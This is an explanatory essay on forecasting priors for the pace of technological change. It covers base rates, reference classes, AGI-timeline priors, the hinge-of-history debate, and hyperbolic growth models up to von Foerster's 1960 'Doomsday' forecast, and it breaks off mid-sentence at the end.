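# How to set priors on the pace of technological change in unprecedented periods

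## What a prior on the pace of change is

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence at hand. For the pace of technological change, the claim might be that growth will speed up, slow down, or stay about the same over the next thirty years. Forecasters usually take this probability from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in comparable cases. Someone who learned that growth had doubled during one decade out of fifty would start near 2%.

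Base rates are hard to use when the forecaster thinks the present is unlike any earlier period, because they come from the past. Using the whole historical record assumes that the past still applies, which is the point in question, but without any of the record the forecaster has only intuition to start from. Any method for setting a prior on an unprecedented period therefore has to use part of the record and discard the rest, and methods differ in which parts they keep.

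The starting point can matter a great deal, even with good evidence. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a set of course notes, works through a case with the numbers of a medical screening test. Say that 0.5% of a population has a disease, and that the test comes back positive for 99% of the people who have it and for 2% of those who don't. Write the prior as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. That gives 0.005/0.995, or about 1 to 199. A positive result is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, times as probable if the patient is ill as if she is well. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor, and updating is just multiplication:

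posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor ≈ 1/199 × 49.5 ≈ 1/4

So the patient has about a one in five chance of being ill, because the disease is rare, even though the test is good. Now suppose she came to a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, and her doctor starts from that figure. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same positive result raises the odds to 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85% that she is ill.

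### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of base rates while working on a textbook. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. About a year into the work, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished, and the finished projects he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average, although his written estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team needed another eight years to finish the book.

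The team forecast from the details of its own case, such as the number of chapters and the time the first two had taken. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called this the inside view. The outside view uses the record of comparable cases instead. Kahneman advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting for what is known about the case. In the terms of the medical example, Fox's 40% is the prior and the quality of the team is the evidence. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and claims only that an outside view will give the right ballpark "if the reference class is properly chosen".

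That condition is hard to meet for the pace of change, because there have been far fewer industrial revolutions than curriculum teams Fox could recall. *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes the claim that people must use the outside view to forecast an AI takeoff (a rapid rise in what AI can do) because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs already. He also complains that people have stretched the term well beyond its original meaning to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. A hunch can then seem more credible because it is called an outside view, even though the speaker has not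 used the method that earned the term its good reputation.

*When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, a guide from the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes similar confusion about the term "base rate". A reference class is a set of cases, a base rate is a frequency within that set, and a prior is a probability that somebody holds, whether or not it came from a base rate.

Kokotajlo's point about missing cases seems right, but it doesn't show that the inside view is better. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe in their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that nobody can score forecasts of a one-time event that has not yet happened. This applies to detailed causal models as much as to historical averages.

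### Choosing a reference class

The patient in the medical example belonged to both the general population and the clinic's population, and her probability of illness depended on which one her doctor considered. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also applies to people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that a prior is only a personal judgment.

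The standard advice still comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and Loui (2013) restates it in *Computing Reference Classes* as using the narrowest class that includes the event and has adequate statistics. These requirements conflict because narrower classes contain fewer cases. Manheim, in *Multitudinous outside views*, illustrates the problem with the question of how long Kim Jong Un will live. One could consult the life expectancy of North Korean men, or that of his family, in which a brother died at 46 and a grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries seem a better class, and dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme seem better still, but Kim is the only member of that last class.

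*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The pace of change over the coming decades is an individual case, so by this argument statistics cannot settle which reference class to use for it.

Tom Davidson (2021), in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, quantified how much the choice can matter. He wanted a prior for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. One input was the chance that a research effort would succeed in its first year, which he tried to estimate using four reference classes.

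| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's rating of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a more aggressive assumption | Weakly informative |
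| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

If we count from 1956 and account for nobody having built AGI by 2020, a first-year chance of 1/50 gives a 12% probability of AGI by 2036. A first-year chance of 1/3000, from the same row of the table, gives 0.5%. Reichenbach's demands conflict here too. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. The class he finds most relevant rests on a list of eleven past successes, and he tried to correct for the failures it leaves out. He settled on a first-year chance near 1/300, which gives about 4% by 2036, and called all of the arguments fairly weak.

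Manheim concludes that every reference class depends on some model of the world. Someone who puts AI under "much-hyped technologies" and someone who puts it under "the evolution of intelligence" disagree about how AI works before they count any cases. Manheim proposes consulting several reference classes, which is sensible but leaves open how much weight each should get.

### Growth, hazard and acceleration

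Even with the reference class fixed, a forecaster has to know which quantity "the rate of change" refers to. People use the phrase for at least three: the growth rate of something, the hazard rate of a transition, and the change in the growth rate.

**The growth rate** is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. If this rate, g, stays constant, the quantity grows exponentially. It multiplies by (1 + g)^t in t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. An economy doubles in about 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, about 23 years at 3%, and about two years and eight months at 30%. Small differences compound, so over a century output multiplies by about 7 at 2% and by about 19 at 3%.

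Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, but it is easy to mistake for acceleration because the yearly additions keep getting bigger. An economy of 100 units that grows at 2% a year adds 2 units in its first year and about 8 units a year seventy years later.

**The hazard rate** is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's model treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success, which is the hazard rate. For the economy, the event of interest is a transition, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate like the one that came with industrialisation.

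**The change in the growth rate** is acceleration or deceleration proper. Sarma and colleagues report an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task, in the time that a human professional would need, that an AI agent can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, which is a growth rate. More recent data suggested that the doubling time itself was shrinking, which is acceleration. The distinction has practical consequences: on the longer trend, Sarma and colleagues expect agents to manage week-long projects by the late 2020s, and if the faster pace persists, as early as late 2026 or early 2027. (When the growth rate keeps rising with the size of the quantity, the growth is hyperbolic, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date.)

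Evidence about one of these quantities may be very weak evidence about another. For example, a century of smooth growth can give a precise estimate of the growth rate but leave the hazard of a transition very uncertain. Suppose that an economy has grown at a steady 2% for a hundred years. Anna thinks it always will, while Ben thinks it will do so until a transition arrives, which has a hazard of 1% a year. A century without a transition was certain if Anna is right, and had a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, if Ben is right. The Bayes factor in Anna's favour is therefore only about 2.7, and an onlooker who began at even odds should still give Ben's view a probability of 27%. If Ben had proposed a hazard of 0.1% a year, the Bayes factor would have been just 1.1.

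A quantity that doubles every two years for half a century grows very fast, but it doesn't accelerate, because its growth rate stays constant. Someone who knew for certain that a transition would come next year would still need other evidence to say how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

### What "unprecedented" can mean

"Unprecedented" can mean that a familiar measure has reached an extreme value, that a new cause is at work, or that current conditions cannot last. Past data are useful in all three cases, but for different purposes.

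When a quantity reaches an extreme value, its past changes can be a better guide than its past levels. When Manheim wrote, Tesla's shares stood at $1,800, but for 90% of the previous year they had traded between $200 and $1,000. That year's price levels were a terrible guide. Its price changes were much more useful, though Manheim preferred to estimate the likely size of future changes from option prices. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, is similar. It sets a record nearly every year in a growing economy, so a record level alone is no reason to expect a new growth rate. Forecasters can still use the old data on changes, provided that changes behave at the new level roughly as they did at the old one.

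When a new cause appears, data from before it lose much of their weight as evidence, and if they are left in at full weight they can swamp everything else. Manheim argues that in March 2020 the emerging diseases of the previous decade were clearly the wrong reference class for COVID-19, and that a good forecast needed a model of how the infection spread. Davidson shows the effect of old data by changing the date when his model starts counting failed attempts. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% for any assumed chance of success in the first year between 1/1000 and 1/50. Starting in 1956 gives between 1.5% and 12%. He considers the 0.2% misleading because the calculation treats a year in the ancient world as equal to a modern year, although technology now advances much faster.

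Anyone who discards old data because a new cause is at work needs to explain what that cause does, and people who agree on the cause can still disagree about its effect. The usual candidate in current debates is AI that automates AI research. Some of the researchers whom Sarma and colleagues survey expect this feedback loop to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to limit the pace. Extrapolating the existing trend can't show which group is right, because extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue.

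Some states cannot last. A pond plant that doubles its area every day and covers an eighth of the pond can double only three more times. Weeks of accurate measurements would help predict its area tomorrow, but extrapolating them to next week would give the wrong answer. The size of the pond also sets only the latest date at which the doubling must stop, as the plant could die tonight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that the present rate of economic growth is a state of this kind. An economy's limits are much harder to locate than a pond's, and its growth might speed up before it slows down. A forecaster who accepts the argument can rule out the same growth rate continuing forever, but still needs to estimate the probability that it changes within the next few decades.

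## What follows if the present era is unstable

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) is written for readers who think growth of a few percent a year is normal. It begins with two charts of the world economy. The one that starts in 1950 shows steady growth, which makes the future look like more of the same. On the one that starts in 5000 BC, the line stays almost flat for thousands of years and then turns nearly vertical.

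From the longer chart he takes the premise that today's growth is extremely fast by historical standards and only a couple of hundred years old. He thinks that science followed a similar path, and points to Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins in 4 million BC but spends 553 of its 654 pages on the years after 1500. (A page count is weak evidence, since historians know far more about recent inventions, but few people would dispute the conclusion.)

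Karnofsky's other premise is that the economy cannot keep growing at this pace for even another 10,000 years, so the pace will have to change. He names three possible outcomes: stagnation, in which growth slows or ends; explosion, in which growth speeds up until it meets physical limits; and collapse, in which a catastrophe prevents the economy from ever regaining today's level of growth. He concludes that the times are unstable and nobody should be surprised by dramatic change.

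### The limit on present growth

The premise about limits rests on a calculation that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose that the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years:

1.02^8200 = 10^(8200 × 0.0086) ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not reach another galaxy in that time even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support about three economies the size of today's.

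The answer hardly depends on the exact number of atoms. At 2% growth the economy becomes ten times larger every 116 years, so if the limit were a thousand times lower, the economy would reach it only about 350 years sooner. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes the same calculation for 10,000 years and gets 10^19 present-day economies per atom. That implies about 10^67 atoms in the galaxy, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

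The growth rate matters much more:

| Yearly growth | Years until the economy is 3 × 10^70 times its present size |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16,300 |
| 2% | 8,200 |
| 3% | 5,500 |
| 30% | 620 |
| 100% | 230 |

Explosive growth would therefore have to be brief. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

Energy may run out sooner than atoms. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which is slower than it has grown in the United States since the 1600s. At that rate, energy use would grow nearly tenfold every century, and within 2,500 years people would use as much energy as all the stars in the galaxy produce. This limit applies to energy use rather than economic output, so the economy could keep growing for a while afterwards if people learned to produce more with each unit of energy.

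### Whether value needs matter

Some readers objected that economic value might keep growing without using more matter, as people find better ways to live. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, agrees that this is conceivable. If the market valued some new experience at 10^85 dollars, about 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year, a single purchase would make the economy large enough. But he argues that, at that price, someone who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output, and who cared only about average payoffs, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having the experience. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who took that gamble, they would probably all lose.

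Karnofsky then tries to find a ceiling on the size of the economy. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, which is surely too generous, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. He calculates that an economy growing 2% a year would reach that level in 9,150 years. (He counts 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year, ten times too many, but correcting this brings the date forward by only a little over a century.) After another 1,200 years of growth at that rate, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better than one made up entirely of those best seconds.

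The reply works only if 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value. Karnofsky sets aside the possibility that official figures overstate the real gains and could continue to do so. He also says he never intended a mathematical proof, and falls back on asking why anyone would expect a trend a couple of hundred years old to last another ten thousand. That is a fair challenge to a forecast about the next ten thousand years. But a forecast about the next thirty requires the trend to last only about 15% longer than it already has, and neither the argument about atoms nor the one about the perfect year gives any reason to doubt that it will.

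### What the limit implies for this century

The number of atoms sets only a latest date for the end of 2% growth, so estimating the probability that it ends this century requires an assumption about when the end is likely to come. The simplest assumption is that growth is equally likely to end in each of the 82 centuries before that date, which gives a probability of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for this century and less than 0.4% for the next thirty years. The limit on energy leaves only 25 centuries, which raises the probability for this century to 4%. These probabilities are low for an era that Karnofsky calls unstable, and the assumption of equal likelihood is arbitrary.

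The limit also doesn't determine whether growth will speed up or slow down, and it doesn't require a sudden change. If growth declined evenly from 2% to zero over the next five thousand years, the economy would stay far below the limit. Growth would fall by 0.04 percentage points per century, too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice any instability.

A higher figure, or a reason to expect explosion in particular, requires further premises about trends or causes. Karnofsky adds that the acceleration in the long-run data may resume. He cites a projection by David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, in which growth becomes infinite this century, and takes this to mean that growth would become as fast as possible before it hit the limits. The summary of his *most important century* series says that people could reach the limits this century if growth accelerates further, in line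 with its history. Karnofsky also proposes that this could be caused by a technology that could copy human minds or do the same work, as advanced AI might, because it would greatly increase the number of minds working on new technology.

The trend's age could also raise the 1.2% figure. Gott's rule, which estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far, makes an end to the trend this century much more probable than that, but it doesn't favour explosion over stagnation. For stagnation, MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the most advanced economies has already slowed, and population trends that could slow it further or turn it negative by the end of this century. Collapse requires a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in his charts points to one.

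These premises can largely determine the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the old acceleration will resume, and that if it does, a transition this century is 50% likely. If it doesn't, she thinks present growth is equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries, which gives about 1.2% for this one. Her probability of a transition this century is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.012, or about 11%. Ten of those eleven percentage points come from her opinion about acceleration, and one comes from the limit on atoms.

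The physical limit is more useful against someone who treats steady growth as a law of nature and therefore puts the probability of any transition near zero. Such a person has to accept that steady growth will end at some point, and then needs a reason to think it won't end soon.

### The presumption that our century is typical

One such reason is that any given century is probably an ordinary one. MacAskill uses this idea to argue against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "We live during the hinge of history". MacAskill wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later use, since money that earns 5% a year is worth 17,000 times as much after two centuries. He therefore defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good one can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Under this definition, Parfit's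 claim means that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason, before looking at any evidence, as if they were random members of the whole population. For example, the prior probability of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the number still to come could be a trillion trillion, and the probability falls to 1 in a million trillion.

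Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill says that, by comparison, a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and that the conventional threshold for "decisive" evidence is 100. He doesn't see how informal arguments about future technologies could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

MacAskill also thinks that the hinge claim is "fishy", which is different from being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but a player who sees a jumbled order has no reason to doubt that someone shuffled the pack. A player who sees the cards in perfect order does have a reason, because there is a much better explanation. When people seem to be living at the hinge of history, he thinks the better explanation is that they have reasoned badly. He quotes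 Li Si, a philosopher of ancient China, who called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when urging his ruler to conquer the rival states.

In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill used centuries instead of people. He supposed that civilisation could expect about a million more centuries, which gives a prior of 1 in a million that ours is the most influential, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth of them count. He then guessed that about one ordinary century in a hundred would look like the hinge of history to people living in it, as the centuries of the Reformation or the world wars might have. If the true hinge would certainly look like one, the Bayes factor is 100, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. After considering other evidence, he put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, though he called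 this range made-up and very unstable.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says that an argument like this is close to what used to make him hesitate most. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If their future is about as long as their past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and the prior probability that this century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that probability is below 1 in 10 million.

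Karnofsky then adjusts the prior for what is obviously unusual about the present. For most of human history, there were very few people and hardly any cumulative technological progress. Civilisation began only about 10,000 years ago, and people have already built computers and started to explore the solar system. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give this a 10% chance within the next 100 centuries. Either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important century for the launch.

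A similar figure follows from MacAskill's argument about growth. He considers fast growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential because, as Karnofsky also argues, it cannot last. He reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is a period of unusually fast growth, then there is at least a 10% chance that people today are living in the most influential 10,000 years. He stresses that this doesn't single out the present century. Spreading the 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential.

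So the two could agree on roughly 1 in 1,000 before they look at any particular technology. Karnofsky's own estimate is 15% to 30%, which he describes as about a hundred times higher. To get from 1 in 1,000 to that estimate, he needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430.

### Priors that favour early centuries

The philosopher Toby Ord replied under MacAskill's post that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Ord thinks the probability should decline over time because some events can happen only once, such as humanity going extinct or somebody gaining permanent control over the values of all later generations. Suppose such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the chance that it happens in the hundredth is only 0.37%, because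 it will probably have happened before then.

When the hazard is unknown, the decline is slower. Ord uses Laplace's rule, by which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next one, and his preferred variant, which gives about half that chance. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule or 1 in 4,000 by the variant. But Ord would rather count people than centuries, and because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, this raises the chance to 5% or 2.5%.

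Ord argues that MacAskill's conclusion depends on being very confident in a uniform prior. He doesn't insist that his own prior is the best one, but someone who gives it only 10% of the weight, and the other 90% to a prior of 1 in 100,000, ends up at about 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first human would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. If it is known that only three people will ever live, their probabilities of being the most influential person add up to only 3/4, although one of them must be the most influential. The results also depend heavily on the starting date, as Davidson's estimates for AGI did.

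These seem to be serious faults in a prior for superlatives. Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for arbitrary superlatives when the total population is fixed. He would use it for events such as extinction and permanent lock-in, which prevent their own recurrence, and he pointed out that MacAskill's prior makes both almost impossible next century. In his post, MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris calculated that, if the risk of extinction is the same in every century, this implies a risk of about 1 in a billion per century, which is hard to believe in a world with nuclear weapons. MacAskill later reworded the argument in a way that avoids this result.

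History doesn't clearly favour either prior. One commenter under the post observed that a uniform prior over a vast future would have given a tiny probability to life reaching the Moon within humanity's first million years. Another replied that priors like Ord's would have given too low a probability to life taking so long to get there.

In a later chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He accepts that people at earlier times are more likely to be influential, but wants to count the reasons for this as evidence instead of building them into the prior. Both approaches give the same final probability, provided nobody counts the same reasons twice. The choice matters only to someone who stops at the prior and treats it as a presumption against all later arguments.

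Shlegeris also argued that if trillions of people are still to come, the surprising thing is that we live so early, among the first hundred billion or so. If about a tenth of those hundred billion are alive today, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as living this early. He finds it quite plausible that early times are influential, since a small population on one planet can die out in ways that a civilisation spread across the stars cannot. He thinks anyone who insists on being typical should mainly doubt that humanity has a long future, or even that the world is not a simulation.

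In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's wording of the hinge claim assumes humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, whereas Parfit thought humanity's survival was in doubt. If people knew MacAskill's version to be true, they would have no reason to worry about extinction.

Uncertainty about survival also changes the calculation. Let N be the number of people to come, in millions. Mogensen shows that, under the self-sampling assumption, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is E(1/N), the expected value of one divided by N, rather than 1/E(N), one divided by the expected value of N. These can be very different. If N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000, then E(1/N) is about 1 in 20, while 1/E(N) is about 1 in 500,000, because the smaller value of N accounts for almost all of E(1/N) but has little effect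 on E(N).

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. The prior is then at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. It is still low, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of more than 8,000. But much of the remaining improbability comes from counting people rather than centuries. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential century from now on, because it would then be the only one.

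MacAskill also argues, without relying on a prior, that growing knowledge has made later generations more influential and will probably continue to do so. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed in werewolves and had no idea how to help people in the distant future. Mogensen points out that this argument makes the present the most influential time so far, a claim to which the self-sampling assumption would also give a low prior.

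### An important century and a century with a transition

Most of this dispute is about whether the present century is the most important one. Only one century can be the most important, but any number can contain a transition. If a civilisation lasts 1,000 centuries and goes through a transition once every ten centuries on average, someone who lives there and doesn't know the date should give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to her century being the most important, and about 1 in 10 to its containing a transition. A commenter under MacAskill's post made a related distinction between the first year in which anyone was called Steve and the year with the most Steves. First occurrences can cluster early in history even if peaks do not.

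MacAskill's definition of influence makes the hinge claim depend even less on the pace of change. On that definition, a century of explosive growth isn't influential if the people in it are too ignorant to steer events. He suggests that fast growth may reduce the influence of people with long-term aims by upsetting their plans. A century of slow growth could be very influential, for example if people wrote the constitution of a lasting world government during it.

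The low prior is relevant when a forecast claims that a transition will settle everything after it. MacAskill uses it against the view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that either the first superintelligent AI or whoever controls it will determine the rest of history. It applies in the same way to Karnofsky's forecast. He gives a probability of about two thirds by 2100 to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying the first two numbers gives 33%, and including the third gives 17%. These results roughly match the ends of his 15% to 30% range.

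A sceptic who puts the probability that this is the most important century at no more than 1% has to reduce at least one of these numbers. She could keep the two thirds for transformative AI and cut the combined probability of the later steps, given transformative AI, to 1.5%. The one-in-N prior gives her no reason to doubt the technology more than the permanence of its effects.

### The burden of proof

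Karnofsky asks how good a forecast of transformative AI has to be before people should take it seriously. He suspects that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have a low prior in mind. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google, for example, has to explain how it differs from all the startups that didn't become Google. After considering several such priors for AI, he concludes that transformative AI or something equally momentous is somewhat likely this century, even before anyone looks at the details of AI research. Well-researched estimates can therefore be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork.

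He also argues that, since some people will presumably live in the most important century, we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a good objection to rules that almost no evidence could satisfy, such as dismissing every claim that sounds wild. But every low prior misleads the few people for whom the improbable claim is true, and dropping the prior would mislead many others. Suppose there are 1,000 centuries and, as MacAskill guesses, 1% of ordinary centuries look like the most important one. There will be about ten false alarms and one true one, so people who see the signs should think they have about a 1 in 11 chance of living in the most important century. With 100,000 centuries, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and the chance will be about 1 in 1,000.

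The 1 in 1,000 figure can't support Karnofsky's conclusion by itself, since he accepts that it leaves a hundredfold gap. Two other approaches give him more support. Both address whether a transition will come, without requiring this century to be the most important. Davidson starts from how briefly people have been trying to build AI, and his central estimate is a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Roodman's projection puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky also considers the history of AI hype but finds little reason in it for a large discount.

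Growth has been steady for about two hundred years, which is a problem for both approaches. Karnofsky admits this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. His main response is that growth accelerated over most of economic history, so the steady period could be a "blip" that ends when new technology restores the old feedback between growth and innovation. He warns against putting too much weight on the projection, and Roodman says his model is not flexible enough to fit an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

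## Projecting the acceleration of past growth

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but the first doublings of the human economy may have taken thousands of years each. A forecast that extends today's growth rate leaves out this acceleration. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) extends the acceleration instead. Because its model assumes that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, projected output becomes infinite, around 2047.

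### The hyperbolic equation

Let y be output and g its growth rate, and suppose that

g = s·y^B

where s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. With B = 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. With B = 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate, doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

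The growth rate is dy/dt divided by y, so the assumption means that dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). The easiest way to solve this is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks to zero as y goes to infinity. Its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt, which simplifies to −B·s. That is a constant, so y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its present value, y0^(−B), and reaches zero after

T = y0^(−B) / (B·s) = 1 / (B·g0)

years, where g0 is today's growth rate. For B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, T = 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

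Output can become infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the next 13 and the one after that 9, so infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years.

| Years from now | Size of the economy (today = 1) | Yearly growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 19 | 2 | 4.4% |
| 32 | 4 | 6.4% |
| 41 | 8 | 9.4% |
| 47 | 16 | 14% |
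| 52 | 32 | 20% |
| 54 | 64 | 30% |

At a constant 3%, the economy would be only five times its present size after 54 years. The end date is sensitive to the starting growth rate and to B. Lowering starting growth from 3% to 2% moves the date from 61 to 91 years away. Keeping starting growth at 3% but raising B to 1 brings it to 33 years away.

No real economy can be infinite, so the date should be read to mean that growth keeps accelerating until some limit binds. That limit could bind well before the economy runs out of physical resources. Roodman points out that the equation assumes inventions spread instantly and output is reinvested immediately, which is a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. In the example above, growth would reach 180% a year with one year left, and the time it takes to build a factory might well have slowed growth by then.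 We can't use the equation to work out which limit would bind first, or how fast the economy would be growing when it did.

### Why growth might rise with size

The usual reason to expect a positive B is that people can share ideas. A field can feed only so many people, but any number of farmers can use a better way of growing wheat. A larger population has more potential inventors, and each invention benefits more people.

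The economist Michael Kremer built this into a model of population in 1993. Suppose that output is A·P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is the population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that population grows until output per person falls to a subsistence level. Output per person is A·P^(α−1), and for this to stay constant, population must grow at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate c·P. Putting these together,

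growth rate of population = c/(1−α) × P

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Kremer fitted a version of it to population estimates going back a million years and ending in 1960. As Roodman reports, one of his estimates of B was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

The same thing can happen to output. In an account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, as if there were two economies, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. Investment is then four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from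 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast is by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, which the journal *Science* published in 1960. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and the other two were his students. They took 24 estimates of world population from roughly the past two thousand years and fitted the curve

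N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The exponent equals 1/B, so their B was almost exactly 1, as in Kremer's later model.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented the forecast as the work of a man with "earnest and scholarly equations". The paper warned that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Roodman thinks that the authors had their tongues in their cheeks, since they chose a Friday the 13th. (It was also von Foerster's birthday.)

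Some newspapers still get the mathematics wrong. El Cronista's *Faltan dos años para el fin del mundo*, for example, has population growing exponentially towards infinity in 2026. Exponential growth never reaches infinity at any date. If population had kept growing at its average rate for the 1950s, about 1.9% a year, there would be 10.5 billion people in November 2026. The distinction also matters for judging the forecast, because the exponential projection did at least as well for thirty years:

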